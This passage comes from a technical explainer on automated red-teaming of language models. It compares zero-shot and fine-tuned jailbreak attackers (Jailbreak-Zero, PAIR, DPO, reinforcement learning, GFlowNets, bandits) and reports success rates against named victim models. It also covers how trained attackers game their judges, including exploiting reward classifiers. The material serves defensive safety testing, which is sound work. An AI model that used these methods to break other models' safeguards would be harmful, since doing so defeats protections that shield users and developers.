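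The low rates for GPT-5 could also reflect poor transfer. If the prompts came from the same two Llama surrogates as before, the test may have missed prompts that fail on a small Llama model but work on GPT-5. OpenAI could score the 1,000 candidates directly on GPT-5, which would probably give a higher success rate.

### Results on written policies

The policy tests have no selection step, so the average success rate measures the attacker's typical prompt rather than its best. Hu and colleagues measured a rate of 19.8% on Llama 3.1 70B and 21.1% on the 8B version. The rate was between 28% and 30% on the Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models, and about 22% on the Qwen 3 models. Within each family, rates differed by at most 1.3 percentage points between model sizes, so how developers had trained a family mattered more here than model size.

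Success rates for individual policies varied widely around the average. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate was below 10% for five of the 14 policies: sex-related crimes, privacy, sexual content, elections and code interpreter abuse. More samples would yield more successes on these policies but wouldn't raise the success rate.

Hu and colleagues also tried two ways of improving the prompts without training the attacker. In one, intended to increase diversity, they generated half the prompts as usual, then generated each remaining prompt by showing the attacker one of the successful ones and asking for a different topic. The average number of topics per policy rose from 196.1 to 225.3, but the success rate fell from 21.1% to 16.3%.

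To make the prompts more like those of real users, they mixed in a small language model trained on real user prompts. At each step, the next token came from the blend

(1 − α) · p(attacker) + α · p(user model)

where p is the probability that each model gives to a token, and α sets the weight of the user model. With α at 0.2, fidelity rose only from 0.475 to 0.498, and the success rate fell to 12.6%. Neither method seems worth its cost if the aim is to find as many failures as possible.

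### The attacker model matters more than its instructions

Hu and colleagues replaced the attacker and its instructions to find out what explains the HarmBench results. The replacement instructions came from PAIR, an older attack that relies on strategies people devised.

| Attacker | Instructions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Jailbreak-Zero | 99.5% | 96.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | PAIR | 99.5% | 96.5% |
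| Qwen 2.5 32B | Jailbreak-Zero | 94.0% | 85.0% |
| Mistral 24B | Jailbreak-Zero | 93.0% | 86.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | Jailbreak-Zero | 82.0% | 30.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | PAIR | 80.5% | 33.0% |

Using different instructions changed the success rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, so the hand-written strategies in PAIR's version added almost nothing. But two sets of instructions are a small sample.

Changing the attacker had a much larger effect, especially on the more robust victim. With Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023, success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 96.0% to 30.5%. A tester who had used only Vicuna would have concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was far safer than GPT-4o, although the two look almost equally vulnerable when Gemma is the attacker.

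Panfilov and colleagues studied this effect across more than 600 attacker-victim pairs. They ran four attacks, all built on human-written prompts, on 50 HarmBench behaviours with up to 25 tries each. Safety-trained models often refuse to act as attackers, so the researchers first fine-tuned their 22 attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove the refusals. They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects.

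An attacker's average success rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. The link was strongest for the social-science questions, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that good attackers draw on psychological insight and persuasion. Against any one victim, success depended on the gap between the two models. If a and t are the exam scores of attacker and victim as fractions, the gap is

δ = log(a / (1 − a)) − log(t / (1 − t))

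and the median curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted is

ASR = 1 / (1 + exp(−(1.73δ − 0.79)))

The formula gives 31% for two models with equal scores. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62% on the exam. By the formula, it would break 68% of behaviours on a victim that scores 40%, but only 5% on one that scores 85%.

Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their exam scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues suspect that heavier safety training explains this. Jailbreak-Zero reports an exception in the other direction, in which Gemma 3 27B broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 96% of the behaviours despite probably being less capable. Gemma had 1,000 candidates per behaviour, while Panfilov's attackers had 25 tries and faced victims that had been given an extra safety instruction. Panfilov's curve therefore describes particular attacks on a small budget, not a limit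 on what a weaker attacker can do. Even so, a low success rate from an attacker less capable than the victim is weak evidence of safety, and the developer should repeat the test with the strongest attacker available.

A high exam score doesn't guarantee a good attacker either. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models hold ten-turn conversations with nine victims about 70 harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful only if the reply got the highest harm score. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on at least one victim for 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so for only 12.86%. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the victim, or confused the two roles and steered the conversation towards safe topics. It's worth reading a few dozen of the attacker's prompts before a long test to check for such failures.

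Hagendorff and colleagues also report an overall success rate of 97.14%, which counts a request as broken if any of the 36 attacker-victim pairs succeeded. With all four attackers combined, the rate for individual victims ranged from 90% for DeepSeek-V3 to 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet, or two requests out of 70. That 2.86% isn't comparable with the 70.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on HarmBench, since the requests, numbers of tries and thresholds for harm all differed. The attackers' instructions included persuasion strategies, and the attackers added little of their own, so the study isn't good evidence about attackers that have to invent their own methods.

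Training may let an attacker break a much larger model. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey with later updates, describes attackers with only one billion parameters that did this after reinforcement learning.

### Parallel sampling or step-by-step refinement?

Hu and colleagues argue that, for a fixed budget, sampling many independent prompts works better than refining a few. They compared Jailbreak-Zero with two attacks that refine their prompts, PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo. In PAIR, the attacker reads the victim's reply and a judge's feedback, rewrites its prompt, and tries again. AutoDAN-Turbo also looks for strategies that work and reuses them on later behaviours. All three attacks used Gemma 3 27B as the attacker. They were compared once with equal numbers of attacker queries and once with equal numbers of tokens, counting each output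 token as three input tokens.

| Attack | Same queries: GPT-4o | Same queries: Claude 3.5 | Same tokens: GPT-4o | Same tokens: Claude 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-Zero | 98.0% | 92.0% | 98.0% | 92.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 91.0% | 37.5% | 86.5% | 37.0% |
| PAIR | 56.5% | 28.0% | 39.0% | 22.0% |

Jailbreak-Zero wins every comparison, by a wide margin on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But PAIR does much better under these fairer conditions, breaking 22% to 28% of behaviours on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 3.0% in the main results.

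Neither comparison matches the attacks on every resource they use. Counting attacker queries leaves out the ten surrogate replies and ten verdicts that Jailbreak-Zero needs for each candidate. Hu and colleagues don't state whether the token count includes these, or how many queries each attack sent to the victim. Jailbreak-Zero may well have sent fewer, since an attack that refines on the victim needs a reply from it at every step.

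Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI got the opposite result when they held victim queries equal. Their paper, *GPT-Red*, describes an attacker trained to find prompt injections, but this experiment used an internal model that had neither that training nor refusal training. The model made independent attempts in one condition, and in the other it could query the victim repeatedly, read the results and revise its attack. Both approaches improved with more queries, but the sequential one did better, and its lead grew as the number of queries rose.

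The two results don't contradict each other, because the experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Hu and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Held equal | Attacker queries, or tokens | Victim queries |
| Task | Elicit content that safety training forbids | Make the victim break a higher-priority instruction |
| Parallel attack | Best prompts, chosen on surrogates | Independent attempts, no surrogate |
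| Feedback for refinement | Victim's reply and a judge's feedback | Can also include token probabilities |
| Victim | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | A GPT-5-series model |

The choice of budget alone could reverse the ranking. When victim queries are limited, an independent attempt that fails wastes a query, while a sequential attacker learns from the failure. Jailbreak-Zero avoids most of this waste by trying its prompts on the surrogates first, which the independent attacker in OpenAI's experiment couldn't do.

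The task also matters, because replies reveal more in some tasks than in others. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the victim must keep a PIN secret, and the trained GPT-Red learned to narrow down the possibilities query by query. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, but 14 queries are enough to find it if each reply rules out half of those that remain. Independent guesses can't use earlier replies in this way. A refusal usually reveals less, and it may be the same stock sentence whatever the prompt.

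The attacker's access also differs, because the tool that Wallace and colleagues built can return the probability of each token in the victim's output. With those probabilities, the attacker may be able to detect that a failed attack came close, which it could not do under strict black-box access.

Sampling and selecting is probably the better choice for an outsider who pays for each query to a closed model and has a good surrogate. A developer can query the victim freely, so it could use both methods by sampling several hundred prompts, scoring them on the victim itself, and having the attacker refine the most promising ones. Neither team tested this combination, or compared surrogate selection with refinement at equal victim queries on ordinary refusals. A developer who runs the comparison should report victim queries, surrogate replies and attacker tokens separately, since the winner may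 depend on which is held fixed.

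## Fine-tuning the attacker on one victim's replies

A zero-shot attack produces thousands of prompts, along with the victim's replies and the judge's verdicts for each. Fine-tuning trains the attacker on this record to write more prompts like the ones that worked on this victim.

A black-box tester can't get gradients from the victim, but doesn't need them, because training changes only the attacker, whose weights are available. The victim's replies affect training only through the judge's score for each one. The tester can use the attacker's weights to calculate how to make any given prompt more or less likely, and the score determines the direction and size of the change. Training consists of sampling prompts from the attacker, collecting the victim's replies, judging them, and raising the probability of the prompts that scored well.

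The simplest method is to fine-tune the attacker only on its successful prompts. Perez and colleagues did this with 90% of the questions that had drawn offensive replies, training on them only once to preserve variety. But this method ignores the failed prompts, which make up most of the data when the victim is robust.

### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a way to train a model on pairs of texts, one preferred to the other. They designed the method, known as DPO, for models such as chatbots, where people choose the better of two answers. For an attacker, the two texts are attack prompts, and the victim's replies determine which one is preferred. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

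L = −E[ log σ( β · log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β · log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

where

- x is the instruction to the attacker, including the description of the harm;
- y_w is the chosen prompt, which worked, and y_l is the rejected one;
- π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the attacker, with its current weights θ, writes prompt y when given x;
- π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the attacker from before training, called the reference model;
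- β is a positive number that controls how far the attacker may drift from the reference;
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1;
- E is the average over all the pairs.

The loss falls when the chosen prompt becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model.

Suppose the reference model writes chosen prompt A with probability 0.010 and rejected prompt B with probability 0.020, and β is 0.1. (Real prompts have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) Before training, the attacker and the reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is 0.693. Training then raises the attacker's probability of writing A to 0.030 and lowers its probability of writing B to 0.005. The ratios are now 3 and 0.25, with logarithms of 1.10 and −1.39. The difference is 2.48, and multiplying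 it by β gives 0.248. Since σ(0.248) is 0.562, the loss is now 0.577.

With a smaller β, the attacker has to move further from the reference to reach the same loss. To raise σ to 0.9, the odds of A against B must grow by a factor of 9^(1/β), which is 81 when β is 0.5 and about 3.5 billion when β is 0.1. Even the larger factor requires only a small change per token. If both prompts are 100 tokens long, the attacker can reach it by multiplying the probability of each token in A by about 1.12 and dividing that of each token in B by the same amount.

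The loss can also fall while the successful prompt becomes less likely. If the probability of A drops from 0.010 to 0.005 and that of B from 0.020 to 0.001, the loss is 0.585, well below its starting value. Testers should therefore track both the loss and the probability of the chosen prompts during training.

Each training step gives more weight to pairs that the attacker, relative to the reference model, still ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

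### How Jailbreak-Zero builds its pairs

Hu and colleagues fine-tune Gemma 3 27B, the attacker from their zero-shot tests, with DPO. The chosen prompts are those that scored 5, meaning the judge marked all five of the victim's replies harmful. The rejected prompts are a random sample of those that scored 3 or less.

Leaving out prompts that scored 4 sharpens the contrast, but five replies are still a noisy measure. A prompt with a 70% chance of drawing a harmful reply scores 5 about 17% of the time and 3 or less about 47% of the time, so two equally good prompts can end up on opposite sides of a pair.

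The two prompts in a pair share a policy, such as "non-violent crimes", but can be about different topics. The attacker can therefore lower its loss by switching to topics that the victim handles badly, as well as by wording its requests better. Switching topics is useful for finding weaknesses, but it means that a higher success rate doesn't show that the attacker has become better at eliciting any particular harm.

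Popular approaches also appear many times among the successes, so training on every success would make those approaches even more common. To prevent this, Hu and colleagues embed the chosen prompts and repeatedly find the two most similar. They remove whichever has more close neighbours and protect the other from removal, because it now represents both. One version starts with 5,000 pairs per policy and keeps 2,000. An attacker trained on 2,000 pairs without this filter covered an average of 181.9 topics per policy, compared with 196.1 for the zero-shot attacker, even though many more of the trained attacker's prompts succeeded.

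Another set of pairs trains the attacker to prefer natural wording. Both prompts in each pair succeeded, but the chosen one has low perplexity under a GPT-2 model trained on real user prompts, and the rejected one has high perplexity. Training on these pairs can be expected to lower the attacker's success rate somewhat, because the attacker learns to avoid some prompts that work. The same GPT-2 model also computes the final fidelity score, so some of the improvement in that score could reflect the model's quirks. Hu and colleagues say their conclusions were the same when they computed fidelity with a small Gemma model instead.

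### Reinforcement learning

DPO, as used here, learns from a fixed collection of prompts. In reinforcement learning, the attacker keeps writing new prompts as it trains and learns from the victim's replies to them. It can therefore build on a weakness it finds partway through training, but the victim has to answer prompts throughout.

Let r(y) be the judge's score for the victim's reply to prompt y. The usual aim is to maximise

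E[r(y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected harm, averaged over the prompts the attacker writes. The second penalises drifting from ordinary language. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over the attacker's prompts. It is zero when the attacker matches the reference model and grows as the attacker writes more prompts that the reference model would rarely write. Without this penalty, the attacker could drift into gibberish that happens to score well. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from this objective.

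REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms for this, samples a prompt, gets its score, and changes the attacker's weights in proportion to

(r(y) − b) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

Here ∇ log π_θ(y|x) is the direction in which to change the weights to make prompt y more likely, and b is a baseline, often the average recent score. If the average is 0.2, a success with a score of 1 pushes the prompt's probability up with weight 0.8, and a failure with a score of 0 pushes it down with weight 0.2. If every prompt fails, the attacker has nothing to learn from. When one prompt in a thousand succeeds, a batch of 64 contains a success only about 6% of the time.

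Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses the same basic idea but limits how much one batch can change the probability of what the attacker wrote. This makes it safer to reuse a batch for several updates. PPO doesn't solve the problem of rare successes, and it doesn't reward the attacker for finding more than one kind of prompt.

### Why maximising reward causes mode collapse

Suppose that two kinds of prompt, A and B, always succeed, and that the attacker initially writes A ten times as often as B. It will then receive about ten times as many rewards for A as for B, and each reward for A makes it write A even more often. The objective does not correct this, because an attacker that writes only A gets the same average score as one that writes both.

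In theory, the KL penalty prevents complete collapse. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the best possible attacker under the penalised objective writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(y)/β)

If all successful prompts have the same score, they all become more common by the same factor, so their relative frequencies don't change. But a small β greatly magnifies small differences in score. With β at 0.01, the factor for a prompt that scores 0.95 is 148 times the factor for one that scores 0.90. Training may never reach this ideal, because the attacker learns only from prompts it has tried.

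Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) found in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* that a larger β made the prompts more varied but less effective, because the stronger penalty kept the attacker close to a reference model that was bad at attacking. None of the values they tried gave both variety and success.

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) measured the collapse. The researchers trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo, then gave each attacker ten attempts at each of 654 harmful goals. For the success rates below, the middle column gives the share of prompts whose replies OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged, and the last column gives the share whose replies fulfilled the stated goal. Higher diversity scores mean more varied prompts.

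| Attacker | Diversity | Flagged by the moderation classifier | Fulfilled the stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 1% | not reported |
| Rewarded only for flagged replies | 0.02 | 96% | 0% |
| Also rewarded for novelty | 0.08 | 69% | 1% |
| Rewarded for the specific goal and for staying close to an example | 0.11 | 89% | 15% |
| Also rewarded for differing from its earlier attempts | 0.15 | 86% | 3% |

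The attacker trained only on flagged replies nearly always succeeded, but it had almost stopped varying its prompts.

Testing the prompts on other models can also reveal collapse. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) used REINFORCE to train an attacker against Gemma 2B, a small Google model. After training, 98.45% of its prompts succeeded, but they were almost identical, so a success rate this high can reflect a single weakness. The prompts succeeded 90.81% of the time on one of ten other models and never on the other nine, which included an updated version of Gemma 2B.

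### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues add rewards for prompts that differ from everything the attacker has written so far in training. In simplified form, they maximise

E[ r(y) − β · log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − λ_E · log π_θ(y|x) + λ₁ · B₁(y) + λ₂ · B₂(y) ]

The first two terms are the usual score and drift penalty. The third is an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for being less predictable. B₁ is higher when a prompt shares fewer short runs of words with earlier prompts. B₂ is higher when the prompt's embedding is further from theirs, so a paraphrase of an earlier prompt scores low on B₂. The λs weight the terms.

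The novelty rewards depend on a record of earlier prompts, so a prompt earns a smaller bonus when the attacker repeats it. Randomness alone doesn't reduce the reward for repetition. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the entropy bonus by itself made little difference to diversity, and sampling more randomly during training helped less than the full method.

The attacker may earn its reward by being original instead of effective. Hong and colleagues say that testers have to tune the reward weights to prevent this, and that the right values may depend on the model and task. When Lee and colleagues ran the method with PPO against Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, the prompts were very diverse but none succeeded. Results can also vary greatly between runs, so one training run is not enough to judge the method. Beutel and colleagues trained three attackers with this kind of reward, and their average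 success rate was 69%, with a reported spread of 42 percentage points either way.

An attacker can also score well on a novelty measure without producing new kinds of attack. Beutel and colleagues added a length penalty after finding that attackers could raise their diversity scores by padding prompts with arbitrary text. The novelty-trained attacker's prompts scored better on diversity but still looked fairly uniform to a human reader. Reading a random sample of prompts is a simple check for this.

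Multiplying the rewards instead of adding them can keep novelty from dominating the total. When rewards are added, a useless but original prompt still gets some reward. Beutel and colleagues multiply the scores for success, novelty, closeness to an example and length, so a prompt that scores very low on success gets little reward overall. They also measure novelty mainly by style. They remove the part of each embedding that reflects the goal, so an attacker can't get the novelty reward by inserting a new crime into the same template.

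*CDE* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for language models in general, still adds a bonus to the main reward but caps it at a fraction of that reward. The bonus depends on how improbable a sentence is under the model that wrote it, not on a record of earlier sentences. For a jailbreak attacker, such a cap would mean that an original prompt that scores zero earns no bonus. But if nearly every prompt scores zero, the bonus would disappear when exploration matters most.

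### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues train the attacker to sample prompts in proportion to their reward, rather than to maximise reward. If one prompt has twice the reward of another, the attacker should write it twice as often. They do this with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method for training models to sample in this way.

Their reward combines harm with natural wording:

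R(y) = h(y)^(1/a) · π_ref(y)^(1/b)

Here h(y) is the judge's estimated probability of harm, averaged geometrically over several of the victim's replies, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the original language model would write the prompt. The positive numbers a and b determine how strongly the reward favours harm and natural wording. The loss for a prompt is

L(y) = ( log( Z · π_θ(y) / R(y) ) )²

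where Z is a number learned during training that estimates the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt when π_θ(y) = R(y)/Z, meaning that each prompt appears in proportion to its reward.

Suppose there are only three possible prompts, with rewards of 4, 4 and 2. Z is then 10, and the attacker should write these prompts 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. If it writes the first prompt 90% of the time, Z · π_θ(y) / R(y) is 2.25 instead of 1, so training makes that prompt less common even though it works. Training that only maximised reward would not make this correction.

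If b is 1, the target distribution is the same as the ideal solution of the KL-penalised objective with log h(y) as the reward and a in place of β. But besides using a different objective, a GFlowNet can learn from prompts that the current attacker didn't write. Lee and colleagues draw about half of their training examples from a store of earlier prompts, so the attacker can keep learning from a rare success instead of having to find it again.

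The method is sensitive to a. When a is 0.1, a prompt with a harm score of 0.9 gets 3.2 times the reward of an equally natural prompt with a score of 0.8. When a is 0.01, it gets about 130,000 times the reward, and the attacker is close to collapse again. If a is too large, the attacker writes varied prompts that mostly fail. Against Gemma 2B, only 11.57% of the GFlowNet attacker's prompts succeeded. Lee and colleagues suspect that safety-trained victims give too few harmful replies for the attacker to learn from.

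They therefore add a second stage. They collect every prompt from the first stage that meets minimum scores for harm and natural wording, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on these prompts. They weight the prompts equally, which helps because a prompt that barely passes then counts as much as the best one. The second stage raised the success rate on Gemma 2B to 85.16% and took less than 5% of the total training time.

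When the victim changes, the tester can also send the stored prompts to the new victim, keep those that still work, and repeat only the short second stage. Lee and colleagues did this for five other models and got higher success rates than with the unchanged attacker. This method can work only if enough of the old prompts still succeed, which is uncertain if the new victim was trained on them.

### Adapting without training the weights

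An attacker can also adapt to a victim without any change to its weights. Perez and colleagues put five successful questions into the attacker's instructions as examples, choosing those with higher scores more often. This attacker drew offensive replies about as often as one they fine-tuned on the successes, and its questions were more varied. A tester should try this method before training any weights, because it takes much less compute.

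In another approach, a separate small model learns which instructions to give. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes such a system from the US bank Capital One. The original paper is *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* by Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026).

The system starts with about 50,500 harmful requests and 13,311 jailbreak tactics gathered by earlier researchers. In each trial, it proposes 500 random combinations of a request and one or more tactics. A small neural network predicts how well each combination would work and how uncertain that prediction is. The system then draws a random score for each combination, with a wider spread where the network is less certain, and picks the combination with the highest score, so it can sometimes pick an unfamiliar one. The attacker, Mixtral 8x7B, turns the combination into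 a prompt, the victim replies, and the system uses the judge's verdict to update the small network. It never reuses a combination that has succeeded.

This kind of learner is called a contextual bandit. Its one-tactic version has only 2,201 weights, while the attacker has billions, which stay fixed. The bandit can generalise from few trials because its inputs are embeddings of the requests and tactics, so a success with one request and tactic also raises its predictions for similar combinations.

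Zymet and colleagues ran 10,000 trials on each of three victims, comparing random combinations against two bandits, one tuned to explore widely and the other to concentrate on what worked. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded, according to Llama Guard 2.

| Victim | Random | Exploring bandit | Concentrating bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% |
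| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% |

Only the concentrating bandit more than doubled the success rate of random combination, although Help Net Security attributes this result to the system as a whole. The concentrating bandit also narrowed its search. Against Llama 3 70B, its 4,500 successes came from 1,052 different requests, while the exploring bandit's 1,552 successes came from 1,321. The concentrating bandit's successful prompts were also more alike. It still covered slightly more requests than random combination did, so its search narrowed much less than that of a reward-trained attacker that collapses.

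Some of what the bandit learned transferred between victims. A concentrating bandit trained on Mistral 7B succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama 3 70B, keeping a little under half of the gain from training on Llama itself. A bandit trained on Llama scored 55.5% on Mistral, almost as high as one trained on Mistral. A tester who wants to know how much adapting to a particular victim contributes should therefore compare the adapted attack with both an unadapted attack and one adapted to a different model.

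The bandit's main weakness is poor coverage, because it learns which hand-written strategies work but can't add new ones.

### Exploiting the judge

All these methods reward replies that the judge flags, which aren't always harmful. In the experiment at OpenAI, the attacker that was rewarded only for flagged replies fulfilled none of the stated goals, which it had no incentive to pursue. Even when Beutel and colleagues based half of the success score on the specific goal, the attackers largely ignored it. The score was an average, so a reply that the moderation classifier was certain to flag earned half the maximum score even if it had nothing to do with the goal. Multiplying the two parts would prevent this but make rewards rarer.

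Training can also lead the attacker to prompts whose replies the judge misclassifies. Hong and colleagues report that their novelty-trained attacker found 196 prompts that drew toxic replies from Llama 2 7B. The toxicity classifier scored the replies in the four examples they discuss at 51% to 94%, but all four politely deflect harmless questions, so the scores look like classifier errors. When Lee and colleagues ran the method against the same victim with Llama Guard as the judge, the attacker found no successful prompts, although other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

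DPO has the same problem, because the judge's verdicts decide which prompt in each pair is the chosen one. If Jailbreak-Zero's training data had the same error rate as its policy tests, where reviewers rejected 22 of 140 supposed successes, about 310 of the 2,000 chosen prompts per policy would be false successes, and the attacker would learn to write more prompts like them. One warning sign is that the success rate measured by the original judge rises much faster during training than the rate measured by a second judge or human reviewers.

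### Overfitting to the training policies

A fine-tuned attacker may also overfit to the kinds of harm in its training data. Hu and colleagues trained an attacker on the nine policies where more than 10% of zero-shot prompts had succeeded, then tested it on those nine and the other five. Success rose on both groups, so some of what it learned applied to harms it hadn't trained on. But success on the five unseen policies began to fall when the attacker was trained on more than 3,000 pairs per policy.

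A tester who tracks only the training policies would miss this decline. The remedy is to hold back some policies from training and stop adding data when success on them drops. Hu and colleagues did this and settled on 2,000 pairs per policy. But they chose that amount using results from the same five held-back policies, so the final scores on those policies are slightly optimistic. A stricter test would use one group of unseen policies to choose the amount of data and another to measure the result. That is difficult with only 14 policies, but a developer can write more.

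## What fine-tuning gains over zero-shot attack, and what it costs

Fine-tuning raised the attacker's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 21.1% to as much as 56.2% in the policy tests by Hu and colleagues. The table compares their attackers, all versions of Gemma 3 27B. A prompt succeeds only if Llama Guard 3 marks all five of the victim's replies harmful, and the attacker covers a policy if more than 10% of its prompts succeed.

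| Attacker | Success | Policies covered | Diversity (topics) | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 21.1% | 9 of 14 | 196.1 | 0.475 |
| Zero-shot, adjusted for diversity and fidelity | 15.2% | 7 of 14 | 215.5 | 0.480 |
| Fine-tuned for success, diversity and fidelity | 48.4% | 12 of 14 | 321.0 | 0.506 |
| Fine-tuned for success alone | 56.2% | 13 of 14 | 181.9 | 0.433 |
| Fine-tuned for success and diversity | 52.5% | 12 of 14 | 346.4 | 0.436 |
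| Fine-tuned for success and fidelity | 50.9% | 12 of 14 | 169.2 | 0.553 |

The attacker fine-tuned for all three aims beat the zero-shot attacker on every measure, though it was not the best on any of them. Training for success alone raised the success rate another 7.8 percentage points, but the resulting prompts covered fewer topics and read less like real users' prompts than the zero-shot attacker's did.

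That loss of variety is probably larger than the diversity scores indicate. On the hard policies, a more successful attacker has more prompts that count toward its score, which should raise it. The attacker trained only for success had this advantage and still covered fewer topics.

### The price of variety and natural wording

The zero-shot attacker can be adjusted by asking it for a different topic or by blending in a model of real users' prompts (classifier-free guidance). These adjustments reduce its success more than the equivalent changes to the fine-tuning data reduce the fine-tuned attacker's.

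| Change | Success lost | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot: show a past success, ask for a new topic | 4.8 points | 29.2 topics |
| Fine-tuning: remove similar prompts from the training data | 3.7 points | 164.5 topics |
| Zero-shot: guidance with a weight of 0.2 | 8.5 points | 0.023 fidelity |
| Fine-tuning: add 1,000 pairs that favour natural wording | 5.3 points | 0.120 fidelity |

The difference probably arises because the zero-shot adjustments push the attacker away from its usual prompts without any information about what else works on the victim. The preferred prompts in the fine-tuning data were all successful, so the attacker learns other approaches that work. The zero-shot adjustments are still useful for a quick test because the tester can change them between runs.

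### How large is the gain?

Some of the gain may come from mistakes by Llama Guard 3, which chose the training examples and scored the results. Reviewers confirmed 84.3% of successes overall, but Hu and colleagues don't give the share for each attacker. If 84.3% holds for the zero-shot attacker, 17.8% of its prompts really worked. The gain for the attacker trained on all three aims would then disappear only if fewer than 37% of its successes were real. Such a large drop seems unlikely, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

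The all-five rule can also make the gain look larger. If every prompt has the same chance of drawing a harmful reply, that chance rose from 73% to 86% as the all-five rate rose from 21.1% to 48.4%. If each prompt either always works or never does, the share of harmful replies more than doubled. A tester should report the average share of harmful replies as well as the all-five rate.

Fine-tuning also matters less when the attacker gets many tries. *Not All Turns Matter* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an attacker that converses with the victim for up to five turns. The attacker was Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open model, which they trained with reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of 159 HarmBench behaviours on which the attacker succeeded, where each try is a new conversation.

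| Victim | Untrained, one try | Untrained, three tries | Trained on this victim, one try | Trained on this victim, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.9% | 76.1% | 87.8% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% | 40.9% | 79.7% | 92.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.6% | 42.1% | 84.1% | 96.2% |

Two extra tries gave the untrained attacker 73% of the improvement that training did on Qwen, the easiest victim, but less than a third on the other two victims.

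The same pattern should hold for policies of different difficulty. If a prompt has a 21.1% chance of working and tries are independent, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one of 30 tries will succeed, so fine-tuning can add almost nothing. If the chance is 1%, raising it to 3% increases the chance of success within 30 tries from 26% to 60%. A tester will therefore see the largest benefit on harms that the victim model usually refuses.

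### Harms the attacker did not train on

Those harms also have the fewest successful prompts to train on. To collect 2,000 successes on a policy where one prompt in 1,000 works, a tester would need two million prompts. Training on easier policies would take far fewer, but the tester would have to hope that the skill carries over.

Hu and colleagues tested fine-tuned attackers on nine policies used in training and five unseen ones. Fine-tuning raised attack success two- to fourfold on both groups, but success on the unseen policies fell again beyond 3,000 training examples per policy.

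The unseen policies were those on which fewer than 10% of zero-shot prompts had succeeded. This makes them a demanding test, but low initial success rates also make large multiples easier to reach. A success rate of 5% can quadruple and still be only 20%, whereas a rate of 40% can rise at most 2.5-fold.

Most of the average gain must come from the nine training policies, because the five unseen policies would account for less than a third of the rise from 21.1% to 56.2% even if they had all started just under 10% and quadrupled. Still, the number of covered policies rose from nine to 13. If the attacker that covered 13 also trained on only the nine training policies, at least four of the five unseen policies passed 10%.

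The experiment shows transfer between harms, but only on one victim model, with one set of policies and one judge. Hu and colleagues say it is unclear how far their results carry over to policies that define harm at a different level of detail or set a different threshold for it. A developer with its own rules should check this by holding some of them back from training.

### The cost in victim replies

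Hu and colleagues had the attacker write 20,000 prompts per policy and sampled five victim replies to each. That makes 100,000 replies per policy and 900,000 for the nine training policies, all of which the judge has to evaluate. Testing one trained attacker on all 14 policies takes another 1.4 million replies. In their zero-shot test on HarmBench, they sent the victim only 6,000 prompts.

The attackers trained for diversity may need more, because their training data starts from 5,000 successful prompts per policy. On a policy where 12% of prompts work, collecting 5,000 successful ones takes about 42,000 prompts and over 200,000 replies.

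A developer who has already run the zero-shot test at this scale can reuse the replies, and only needs to train the attacker and test it again. The tester can also collect fewer replies by stopping after two safe ones, which are enough to make a prompt a rejected example. If a fifth of prompts always work and the rest never do, this takes an average of 2.6 replies per prompt instead of five.

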